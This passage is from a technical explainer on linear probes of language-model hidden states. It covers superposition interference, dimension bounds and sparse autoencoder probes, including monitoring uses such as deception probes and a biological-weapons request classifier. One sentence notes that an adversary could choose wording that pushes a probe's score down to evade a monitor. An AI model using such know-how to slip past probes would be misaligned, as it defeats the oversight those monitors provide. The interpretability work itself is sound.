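1. **Check the labels.** Relabel a random sample of texts without looking at the original labels or the probe's scores. If 20 of 200 labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%, and a probe with 90% accuracy may have little left to gain. Then read the probe's most confident errors to look for systematic mistakes.
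2. **Check the text.** Ask careful readers or a strong language model to judge the property from the text alone. If they do no better than the probe, the text may not contain enough information.
3. **Vary the number of examples.** Train on a quarter, half and all of the training texts. If the score is still rising at the end, collect more labels.
4. **Vary the layer and the tokens.** Try several layers, and compare the last token, the mean, the maximum and an attention probe. A clear improvement means that the first probe was reading the wrong place or combining the tokens badly.
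5. **Ask the model.** Put a question about the property after the text and train a new probe on the hidden states that follow, as Tillman and Mossing did. If this helps, the model can compute the property but may not do so when it merely reads the text. If the model also answers at chance level, it may be unable to compute it.
6. **Test the shape.** Train a small neural network on exactly the same single hidden state as the linear probe, so that the choice of token cannot explain a difference. If the network does clearly better, divide the texts by a second property that might interact with the first, such as negation. Exclusive-or is likely if separate linear probes work within each group but one probe fails on both together. If no such division explains the gain, interference from other features becomes a more plausible cause.

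## How does superposition limit a linear probe?

In superposition, feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so a probe for one feature also responds to others. The resulting loss of accuracy depends mainly on how strong the wanted feature is compared with everything else active in the same text.

### Where interference comes from

Suppose a model represents *m* features linearly in *d* dimensions. On a given text, feature *j* has the strength *z*ⱼ and the direction *a*ⱼ, so the hidden state is

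h = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here *A* is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and *z* is the list of strengths, most of which are zero. A probe for feature *i* with the weights *b* gives the score

b · h = zᵢ (b · aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ (b · aⱼ)

If we scale *b* so that *b* · *a*ᵢ = 1, the score is the strength of the wanted feature plus a sum of interference terms. Each term is the strength of another feature multiplied by that feature's overlap with the probe, *b* · *a*ⱼ. A positive overlap raises the score and can cause a false alarm, while a negative one lowers it and can hide the wanted feature. Shi and colleagues include another term for anything in the hidden state that isn't a feature, but the calculations below leave it out.

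With two features in two dimensions, the weights (1, −0.75) removed all interference between "cat" and "happy". Weights like these exist for any number of features up to *d*, as long as no feature's direction is a combination of the others, because the probe's weights can then be at right angles to the directions of all the other features. With more than *d* features, some probes must respond to features they are not meant to detect.

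### How large is the interference?

Take a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a common size, and give every feature a random direction of length 1. The probe measures along the direction of the wanted feature. In *d* dimensions, the overlap between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 here. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their variances add up:

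standard deviation of the interference = √(100 / 4,096) ≈ 0.16

Suppose the wanted feature has strength 1 and is present in half the texts. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe makes a mistake only if the interference exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. That is 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about 0.07% of the time if the interference follows a bell curve. But if the feature's strength is only 0.2, the best threshold is 0.1, or 0.64 standard deviations, and the probe is right just 74% of the time. Vompa (2026) derives the same variance in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. In the paper's simulations, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, the bell curve predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

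The table gives the probe's accuracy for other strengths and numbers of active features.

| Strength of the wanted feature | 10 others active | 100 others active | 1,000 others active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 99.93% | 84% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 74% | 58% |

With 100 other features active, a probe for a feature of strength 0.2 has an AUC of 0.82, which is typical of the harder properties in the survey of 113 datasets. For a feature of strength 1, the AUC is above 0.9999. Interference of this size could therefore explain a plateau for a weak feature, but not for one as strong as the other active features. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real hidden state or how strong they are, so interference is only a possible explanation.

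An error rate of 0.07% is excellent for detecting a single feature but much less satisfactory for listing every feature in a text. If the model has a million features, each with its own probe and a threshold of 0.5, about 690 probes will give false positives on each input, compared with about 100 correct detections. Raising the threshold to 0.74 reduces the false positives to about one per input, but the probes then miss 5% of the features that are present.

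### Can training remove the interference?

A trained probe's weights can point in a different direction from its feature. If only 1,000 other features appeared in the data, training could find weights at right angles to all of them. Removing the components along those 1,000 directions leaves a random direction in 4,096 dimensions with 76% of its squared length on average, so the probe would still detect its own feature, without interference from the others.

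Adjusting a probe's direction to reduce interference from other features stops working when those features far outnumber the dimensions and are all about equally common. Their random directions then fill the space evenly, so any change that reduces the probe's overlap with some features increases its overlap with others. The best direction for the probe is then close to that of the feature it is meant to detect.

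Average squared error can make training look more effective than it is. For evenly spread directions, Shi and colleagues show that optimising a linear decoder reduces this error by a factor of *m*/*d*, or 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The optimised weights point in the same directions as before but are 244 times smaller. The error falls because every reading is close to zero, which is usually the correct strength. The ranking of the texts, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

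Features with similar directions reduce a probe's accuracy more than features with random ones. Suppose a model stores "hateful" and "offensive" along directions with an overlap of 0.9. A probe that measures along the "hateful" direction then gives a score of 0.9 to a tweet that is offensive but not hateful. Training can cancel this by using only the part of the "hateful" direction that is at right angles to "offensive". That part has a length of 0.44, so the weights have to be 2.3 times as large to give a hateful tweet a score of 1. The larger weights also increase the interference from the 100 random features from 0.16 to 0.36, and the error rate rises from 0.07% to about 8%. Cancelling only part of the overlap gives a slightly lower error rate.

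Overlap can also help a probe. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. A text about Christmas is then likely to activate "December" too, which raises the score of a "Christmas" probe. A text about Christmas in July doesn't get this increase.

Interference is therefore a plausible reason for a probe's accuracy to plateau when the wanted feature is weak or closely related to others. When the feature is strong and has a distinct direction, interference is a poor explanation for a low score, and checking the labels, tokens and training data is more likely to reveal the problem.

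### How many dimensions does it take to read every feature?

The example assumed that the active features were chosen at random. Garg and colleagues asked for a much stronger guarantee, in which the model can use any directions, but every feature must be readable on every *k*-sparse input, meaning one with at most *k* active features. They compared linear decoders with decoders that may use any rule.

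The result for arbitrary rules comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that dates from the mid-2000s and studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. It shows that *d* only needs to be of the order of

k log(m/k)

Basis pursuit is one method that achieves this. Among all lists of strengths that rebuild the hidden state exactly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

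In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0), "happy" at (0.6, 0.8) and "question" at (−0.6, 0.8), a probe along the "cat" direction wrongly gave a happy text a score of 0.6. Basis pursuit could rebuild that text's hidden state from "happy" at strength 1, or from "question" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 1.2. It picks "happy" alone because the total strength is smaller, 1 rather than 2.2, and so gives "cat" a strength of zero. The method still needs enough dimensions. For a question about a cat, at (0.4, 0.8), it picks "happy" at 0.83 and "question" at 0.17, and misses the cat, because those strengths add up to 1 while the correct ones add up to 2.

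For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as *k*². If every strength lies between −1 and 1 and every reading must be within ε of the true strength, then for a fixed ε

- a number of dimensions of the order of k² log m is enough, and
- a number of the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k) is necessary.

The proof that the larger number of dimensions is enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*, then *k* active features can interfere by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Two random directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2 exp(−*d*μ²/2). There are about *m*²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is small once *d* is somewhat larger than 4 log(*m*)/μ². Setting μ = ε/*k* makes this threshold 4*k*² log(*m*)/ε².

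The proof of the lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probe weights. It isn't enough to show that feature directions become crowded, because crowded directions can still be readable. Garg and colleagues construct a set in which any two feature directions have a cosine similarity close to 1, by adding the same long vector to all of them. The probes ignore that shared part and read what remains. What matters is the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction, so the proof works with the table of all these overlaps:

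1. Put the overlap *b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j* of an *m* × *m* matrix. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent rows, cannot exceed *d*.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above ε/*k*.
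3. Draw a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there must be many lines, so some probe overlaps by more than ε/*k* with at least 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign. If those *k* features are active together at strength 1, their interference adds up to more than ε, and the reading is wrong.

A monitor usually needs only a yes-or-no decision, but Garg and colleagues show that applying a threshold to the probe's score doesn't remove most of the interference or lower the requirement on *d*. Suppose every feature is either on (1) or off (0), and each probe must score above its threshold exactly when its feature is on. When only the probe's feature is on, the score is 1, so the threshold must be below 1. If *k* other features each overlap with the probe by more than 1/*k*, turning them on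 together gives a score above 1, and so above the threshold, even though the probe's feature is off. By the counting argument, some probe has this problem unless *d* again grows almost as fast as *k*².

Applying a ReLU to the score doesn't help either, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. If its outputs separate the texts with a feature from those without it, the original scores already did. The same is true of any function that never decreases as the score rises. Shi and colleagues place the encoder of a standard ReLU sparse autoencoder in this class.

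A ReLU can improve readings of a feature's strength on average. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension, so *h* = *z*₁ − *z*₂. Each feature is on independently with probability *p*. The best linear reading explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU reads the first feature from positive values of *h* and the second from negative values, and it fails only when both features are on. When *p* is 1%, it explains 99% of each feature's variance.

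With a linear decoder, the average error would have been the same if the network had stored one of these features perfectly and ignored the other. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves this more generally for a simple network that compresses independent sparse features of equal importance into *d* numbers and reconstructs them with the same weights. If the decoder is linear, superposition does not reduce the average squared error below what the network could achieve by storing *d* features separately and dropping the rest.

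### What the formulas give for a typical model

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare how many dimensions linear and non-linear recovery need when 100 of a million features are active at once. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden state with 4,096 entries has enough dimensions for the non-linear method but far too few for the linear one.

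These figures come from setting the unknown constants in both formulas to one, and the true constants could change them considerably. The 920 figure is probably the more reliable. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, non-linear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the formula gives. That would be about 1,840 here, still well below 4,096.

The figure of 20,000 has a weaker basis. The lower bound on linear readings within ε holds only if

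ε > k^(3/2) √5 / √m

For *k* = 100 and *m* = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is 2.2. An error that large would be useless for strengths between −1 and 1, so the theorem does not cover this example. To allow an error of 0.5 with 100 active features, a model would need at least 20 million features. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction unimportant because they mainly study cases where *k* is of the order of log *m*, which is about 14 for a million features.

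The construction that proves the upper bound is no more informative here. For an error of 0.5, it needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million that would give every feature its own dimension. The theorems establish how the required number of dimensions grows when *k* is small compared with *m*, but they do not show that a hidden state with 4,096 entries is five times too small.

### Why typical inputs need fewer dimensions

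A guarantee for every input has to cover the worst case. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the 100 features that overlap most with a particular probe would each have a positive overlap of about 0.06, almost four times the usual size. If only those 100 features were active, the probe would give a score of about 6 even though its own feature is absent. With 100 random features, the interference is usually between −0.3 and 0.3.

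Vompa asks how many dimensions are enough if the readings only have to be right with high probability. He chooses the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. If there is no other noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with a probability of at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

This bound grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*². For 100 active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, it gives about 15,300 dimensions. This is slightly higher than necessary, since the bell-curve calculation gives about 13,100.

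For a million features, the three formulas compare as follows.

| Active features | Non-linear, every input | Linear, every input | Linear, typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 | 15,300 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 | 153,000 |

The columns show how fast each requirement grows, but the numbers within a row are not directly comparable. The columns for every input set the unknown constants to one, while the last column uses explicit constants. The last column also gives a sufficient number, whereas the linear formula for every input comes from a lower bound. The last column's entries for 100 and 1,000 active features are outside the theorem's range.

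Vompa's result permits some failures, so it does not contradict the result of Garg and colleagues. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million. If the readings fail for 1% of these choices, the directions work on almost every randomly chosen input, but they cannot be guaranteed to work on every input.

Which result is more relevant depends on how closely real texts resemble random selections of features. Features that occur together are usually related in meaning, and related features may have similar directions, so ordinary text could produce more interference than Vompa's formula predicts. He acknowledges that his theorem assumes uniformly distributed directions, which language models may not have, and that its connection to language models is speculative. Someone trying to evade a monitor might also look for wording that activates features with negative overlaps,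 and the guarantee for typical inputs would not apply to such deliberately chosen text.

### Reading one concept is easier than reading all of them

Both results concern the accuracy of all *m* readings at once. Neither sets a minimum number of dimensions for reading a single concept, which is usually all that the user of a probe wants to do. A model could reserve one dimension for that concept, at right angles to every other feature, and represent the other 999,999 features in the remaining 4,095 dimensions. The probe would then have no interference, even though many of the other features would be hard to read.

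Training can lead a model to give each of its most important features its own dimension, make moderately important features share dimensions, and drop the rest. This is the best solution in one of the small models that Shi and colleagues review. If language models do the same, the concepts that matter most for predicting text would be easier to read than the average feature. But a concept that a monitor's developers care about may not be among them.

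Reading a single concept takes far fewer dimensions than reading every feature, even when no dimension is reserved for that concept. The factor 2*m* in Vompa's formula comes from adding up the chance of failure for every feature in both directions. For a single feature, an intermediate step in his proof has 2 in place of 2*m*, which lowers the requirement from 15,300 dimensions to about 4,240. The bell curve gives about 2,650, and by that estimate a hidden state with 4,096 entries is large enough. This agrees with the worked example, in which a single probe was almost always right but a million probes produced 690 false alarms per input.

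### Combinations of features that training did not contain

Interference also affects how a probe behaves on new kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a boundary that is flat in terms of feature strengths can become bent in the hidden state, and that the bend may show only on combinations of features absent from the training data. They illustrate this with three features represented in two dimensions, with at most two features active at once. The training data include features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3.

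To see the effect in numbers, place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Strengths range from 0 to 1, and the probe has to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. In a space with one axis for each feature, the boundary is the flat surface *z*₁ = 0.5. In the hidden state, the boundary has two branches that start at (0.5, 0). One runs up and to the left for inputs that combine feature 1 with feature 2, and the other runs down and to the left for inputs that combine feature 1 with feature 3. The branches form a V with an angle of 120 degrees, so no straight line can follow both.

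The training data contain only the upper arm, so a probe can fit them perfectly. With weights (1, 0.58), its score is *z*₁ − *z*₃. Features 1 and 3 never appear together in training, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training example correctly. But when they appear together, feature 3 lowers the score. If both have strength 1, the score is 0 and the probe misses feature 1.

The table shows how often this probe is right if the strengths of the two active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also shows the accuracy of a probe that treats features 2 and 3 alike, with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.25.

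| Active features | In the training data | Weights (1, 0.58) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 100% | 87.5% |
| 2 and 3 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 3 | no | 62.5% | 87.5% |

The probe that was perfect in training misses three quarters of the positive cases on the new combination. The other probe does better there, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it. Adding examples of the missing combination would therefore help, although no linear probe can be right on all three combinations.

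A non-linear decoder can recover the strengths exactly on all of them. It measures the hidden state along each of the three directions, subtracts the lowest of the three measurements from each, and multiplies by 2/3. If features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, for example, the measurements are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which become 1, 0 and 1. This rule isn't linear, because which measurement it subtracts depends on the input.

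The recovery depends on having at most two active features. Shi and colleagues show that if all three features are equally strong, the same three directions add up to (0, 0). An input with no active features has the same hidden state, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise note that some arrangements of directions give inputs with different labels the same hidden state, so the information is lost, not just hard to read.

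The two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect of a single new feature. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by only about 0.016, so one new feature barely changes the score of a probe that measures along the direction of the feature it is meant to detect. A serious error would require many new features at once, a new feature with a very similar direction, or training data that gave the probe a large weight on the new feature, as happened with feature 3.

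The argument may explain why truth and deception probes with high test scores fail on other kinds of text. But misleading cues in the training data could cause the same failures, and there is no direct evidence yet of how much the bend contributes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed the predicted failure in synthetic data, where they knew every feature. They could not test it on natural text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

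## How are sparse representations learned, and why might they help?

In the example with three features in two dimensions, a non-linear decoder recovered every strength exactly, but it needed the feature directions as input. Nobody has a list of these directions for a real language model. Sparse coding learns them from the hidden states, without labels, by assuming that only a few features are active in any one text.

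### Learning a dictionary

Sparse coding looks for two things at once. One is a dictionary, a matrix *D* whose columns are the feature directions. The other is a sparse code *z* for each hidden state *h*, which is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to minimise the following quantity, added up over all the hidden states:

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

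The reconstruction term, on the left, measures how far the rebuilt hidden state *Dz* is from the real one. The sparsity term grows in proportion to the total strength in the code, and a larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions. Each column of the dictionary can have a length of at most 1. Without this limit, doubling the length of every column and halving every strength would rebuild the same hidden states with half the sparsity penalty.

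The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each hidden state, then holds the codes fixed and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error.

The objective contains no term for meaning. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that rebuilding hidden states sparsely and recovering the model's real features are different goals. Suppose "cat" and "happy" had directions at right angles and always occurred together at strength 1. Two separate dictionary entries would add a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them would rebuild the same hidden state with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.41λ, so the algorithm would merge the two features.

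### Finding the code for one hidden state

Per-sample inference solves the optimisation problem afresh for each hidden state. A common method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). If strengths cannot be negative, it works as follows:

1. Set every strength to zero.
2. Rebuild the hidden state from the current strengths and subtract the result from the real hidden state. What remains is the residual.
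3. Measure the residual along every dictionary direction, and add a fixed fraction η of each measurement to the corresponding strength.
4. Subtract ηλ from every strength, and set any negative strength to zero.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the strengths no longer change.

A faster version, FISTA, gives the strengths momentum by carrying part of each change over into the next round.

The three directions in the earlier example lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose features 1 and 2 both have strength 1. With η = 2/3 and a negligible λ, the loop estimates both strengths as 0.33 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.70 after three, and the estimates approach 1. The estimate for feature 3 stays at zero. With λ = 0.05, the estimates for features 1 and 2 would settle at 0.9, because the sparsity term shrinks the features it keeps as well as removing the others.

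### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the loop with a single step. Its encoder computes the code, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *D* and *b* together to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The training data are hidden states from a large collection of text, and the language model stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains. The code is usually much longer than the hidden state. For Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs whose codes have about 16,000, 131,000 or a million entries.

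The encoder has the same form as the first round of ISTA. Starting from zero, that round gives *z* = ReLU(η*D*ᵀ*h* − ηλ), which is an encoder with weights η*D*ᵀ and bias −ηλ. An SAE can learn other weights and biases, but it has no later rounds to correct mistakes. Each round of ISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice, so 100 rounds take about 200 times as much computation as running the encoder once.

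The table shows what the missing rounds would do in the three-direction example. The encoder here measures the hidden state along each direction and applies a ReLU. The last column gives the result of ISTA with a negligible λ.

| Active features | Measurements along 1, 2, 3 | Code after ReLU | Code after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
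| 1 at strength 0.4, 2 at strength 1 | −0.1, 0.8, −0.7 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 1, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU gives exactly the right code. When two are equally strong, it finds the right pair but halves their strengths. In the last row, it misses feature 1 because feature 2 pushes the measurement along direction 1 below zero. ISTA recovers feature 1 in its second round. The first round gives feature 2 a strength of 0.53, and subtracting that part leaves a residual of 0.17 along direction 1, which is enough to turn feature 1 on.

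A linear probe detects the features just as well as this encoder. A probe that measures along direction 1 and applies a threshold of 0.25 is right in the first two rows and wrong in the third, like the first entry of the ReLU code. Setting the unwanted measurements to zero makes the code tidier but doesn't detect anything new.

Learning better encoder weights can't fully solve the problem. The encoder could give feature 1 a strength of 1 both when it occurs alone and when it occurs with either of the others only if the weights for feature 1 were at right angles to directions 2 and 3. In a plane, only weights of zero are at right angles to both. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that an encoder of this kind cannot always find the best sparse code. Using one trained function instead of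 running a new optimisation for every input is called amortised inference, so this shortfall is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every hidden state.

SAEs differ mainly in how the encoder decides which entries to keep. Suppose the values of *Wh* + *c* for four entries are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4.

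- A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value, here the first three, and relies on the sparsity term to make most values negative.
- A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values. With *k* = 1, it keeps only 0.9.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and keeps values above it at full size. With all thresholds at 0.25, it keeps 0.9 and 0.3.

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the sparsity term of a ReLU SAE shrinks feature strengths, as in the ISTA example. TopK avoids this but requires choosing *k*. In a synthetic experiment described in the survey, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50.

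### From handwritten digits to language models

The TopK rule predates its use on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on images and kept only the *k* largest entries of each code. Logistic regression trained to recognise handwritten digits misclassified 7.20% of them from raw pixels and 1.35% from the codes of an autoencoder trained with *k* = 25. The error rose to 2.10% with *k* = 10, and they attribute this increase to features that cover too much of the image.

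A denoising autoencoder, which doesn't limit the number of active entries, reached an error of 1.95%, so most of the gain over pixels came from learning features, and sparsity added a smaller improvement. A language model's hidden states are already learned features, so a probe on them has less to gain from sparse codes than a classifier on pixels does.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which one encoding step finds the right entries. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, the step succeeds whenever

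kμ ≤ (smallest active strength) / (2 × largest active strength)

For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11, so the theorem covers at most four active features, even if all are equally strong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and one step often works with many more active features. But the theorem guarantees little about language models, where far more features may be active.

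In 2023, several groups applied SAEs to the hidden states of language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presented them as a way to separate features stored in superposition. Training an SAE requires only unlabelled hidden states and orders of magnitude less compute than training the language model. They tested the dictionary entries using automated descriptions and found them easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. This measured whether people could understand the entries, not whether the entries helped a probe classify texts better.

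### Training a probe on the codes

An SAE probe is a classifier that reads the sparse code instead of the hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues build one in three steps. They run the hidden state of each labelled text through the encoder. For every entry of the code, they compute

|mean strength in positive examples − mean strength in negative examples|

and keep the entries with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 of them. They then fit logistic regression to those entries, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets the weights of unhelpful entries to zero.

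One of the earliest tests of such probes was *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a participant in a research programme in autumn 2023. The author hoped that mapping hidden states into a space with more dimensions would make the classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. The author used logistic regression on the last token to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) and SAEs that others had trained. The probes on sparse codes consistently did worse than the probes on hidden states.

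One likely reason, which a commenter found, is that most of the code's many thousands of entries were zero on every text in the dataset, so the code didn't provide a larger space than the hidden state. In an early layer, the same two entries were active across all the reviews, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. In the last layers, hundreds were active, which is still no more than the roughly 1,000 numbers in the hidden state. The test covered one property, and the SAEs rebuilt the hidden states poorly, so the test shows little about what better SAEs could do.

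### Can a probe on codes beat a probe on hidden states?

There is a general argument that it cannot, at least on the kind of text both probes were trained on. If the code were simply *Wh* + *c*, then an SAE probe with the weights *v* would give the score

v · (Wh + c) = (Wᵀv) · h + v · c

This is also the score of a linear probe on the hidden state with weights *W*ᵀ*v*. The baseline probe could represent any boundary that the SAE probe could, so the best baseline would be at least as accurate.

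The ReLU makes the argument invalid. Garg and colleagues proved that a ReLU on a single entry adds little. But an SAE probe can sum several entries after the ReLU, which lets it draw boundaries that no linear probe on the hidden state can.

Suppose a probe has to detect whether any of the three features is active, and at most two are active at once. A text with none of them has the hidden state (0, 0), so its score is *b*, which must be negative for the probe to classify it correctly. The three directions add up to zero, so the scores for texts with one active feature, *w* · *a*₁ + *b*, *w* · *a*₂ + *b* and *w* · *a*₃ + *b*, add up to 3*b*. At least one of these scores must then also be negative, so every linear probe misclassifies at least one text. The entries of the ReLU code add up to 1 when one or two features are active at strength 1, and to 0 when none is, so an SAE probe with equal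 weights is always right.

This could matter for a broad property that consists of many narrow ones. The earlier example had a hidden state with 4,096 entries, random feature directions and 100 unrelated features active at strength 1. Suppose the model also has a separate feature for each of 200 digestive diseases, and each positive text activates one of them at strength 1. The best linear probe points along the average of the 200 directions. Its overlap with each disease's direction is only 0.07, while the interference from the unrelated features has a standard deviation of 0.16, so its AUC is about 0.63.

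An SAE with a JumpReLU can do much better than a linear probe. If the SAE has an entry for each disease and a threshold of 0.74, a probe that adds up these entries catches about 95% of the positive texts and flags about 0.02% of the others. A linear probe that caught 95% would flag 88% of the others. The SAE helps because its thresholds remove the interference from each entry before the probe adds the entries up.

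This is the best case for the claim that sparse codes remove interference. It assumes that the disease features have unrelated directions and that the SAE has learned a separate, accurate entry for each disease. Real disease features probably share something. If each overlapped by 0.3 with one shared direction, a linear probe along that direction would have an AUC above 0.9, leaving much less room for the SAE to improve on it.

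An SAE probe is in effect a neural network with one hidden layer, whose first layer was trained on unlabelled text. Logistic regression usually beat small neural networks in the survey of 113 datasets. This is only weak evidence against SAE probes, because the first layer of those networks was trained on about 1,000 labelled texts.

An SAE can also discard useful information, since its decoder never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting harmful requests related to biological weapons. The researchers trained one classifier on the SAE's code and another on the residual, the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to rebuild. The classifier trained on the residual worked about as well as those trained on the code or the full hidden state.

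They suggest that shrinkage may be responsible. If an SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 1 at 0.95, the remaining 0.05 stays in the residual along the same direction, and a probe can make up for its small size with a larger weight. The code and the residual would then contain copies of the same information. Where the code did worse than the hidden state, adding the residual classifier's predictions closed the gap, so the code had lost some information.

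### Do sparse codes need fewer labels?

A baseline probe has to learn thousands of weights. If a concept matches a single code entry, an SAE probe only has to find that entry and set a threshold, which should take fewer examples. The formula for difference-of-means probes gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. For 100 labelled texts, it predicts 73% accuracy with 4,000 entries and 96% with 128 entries that separate the classes equally well. But if those 128 entries preserve only half the distance between the classes, the predicted accuracy falls to 75%, and the gain almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that the researcher already knows which entries to keep, whereas with an SAE probe the researcher has to choose them using the same few labels.

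The benefit therefore depends on how closely the entries match the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one entry that detects the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 and another that detects places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. For other properties the best entry is much weaker, with an AUC of 0.76 for grammatical errors and 0.782 for whether a headline dates from Barack Obama's presidency. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two reasons for poor matches. An SAE may split a concept across several entries, or a specialised entry may take over some of a broader entry's cases, so that the broader entry stays at zero in those cases even though its concept is present.

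An entry that closely matches a concept can still be narrower than the concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" texts into French, the entry's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64, because it responds mainly to the English phrase. Adding SAE probes to the available methods didn't improve average results across all their datasets at any training size.

### Names that expose misleading cues

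The thousands of weights in a baseline probe have no individual meanings. Each entry in a sparse code, however, can be given a name. Researchers usually do this by collecting the texts that activate the entry most and asking a language model what they have in common. When a probe is trained on the code, the names of the entries with the largest weights may show that it relies on something irrelevant.

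Bricken and colleagues found such a case in their classifier for biological weapons. One entry that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on formatting instructions for academic papers, such as a word count and italic headers. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless. Using this cue had raised the classifier's ordinary test scores, and removing the entry and retraining made it worse on several synthetic datasets but not on the prompts written by people.

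Baseline probes can expose cues too. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT dataset because an SAE entry with an AUC of 0.82 responded mostly to full stops. They then ran the baseline probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also gave punctuation the highest scores. The SAE still has practical advantages, because names for many entries are already available on public websites and a code can separate several cues that a baseline probe combines into one score.

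The names given to entries can be wrong. The automatic description of the entry for Italy was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a researcher who trusted it would have rejected a good entry as a misleading cue. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend treating a name as a hypothesis and testing it on new texts, including texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it.

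Code entries may also help to find wrong labels. In the grammar dataset CoLA, the entry for grammatical errors did better than a 128-entry SAE probe on the sentences that the three language models judged mislabelled, and the SAE probe did better than the baseline. A classifier that uses a single entry can hardly fit wrong labels. But over all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate when measured against the language models' judgements, so the single entry must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. As noted earlier, the baseline probe's most confident errors also reveal wrong labels.

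### Properties nobody thought to label

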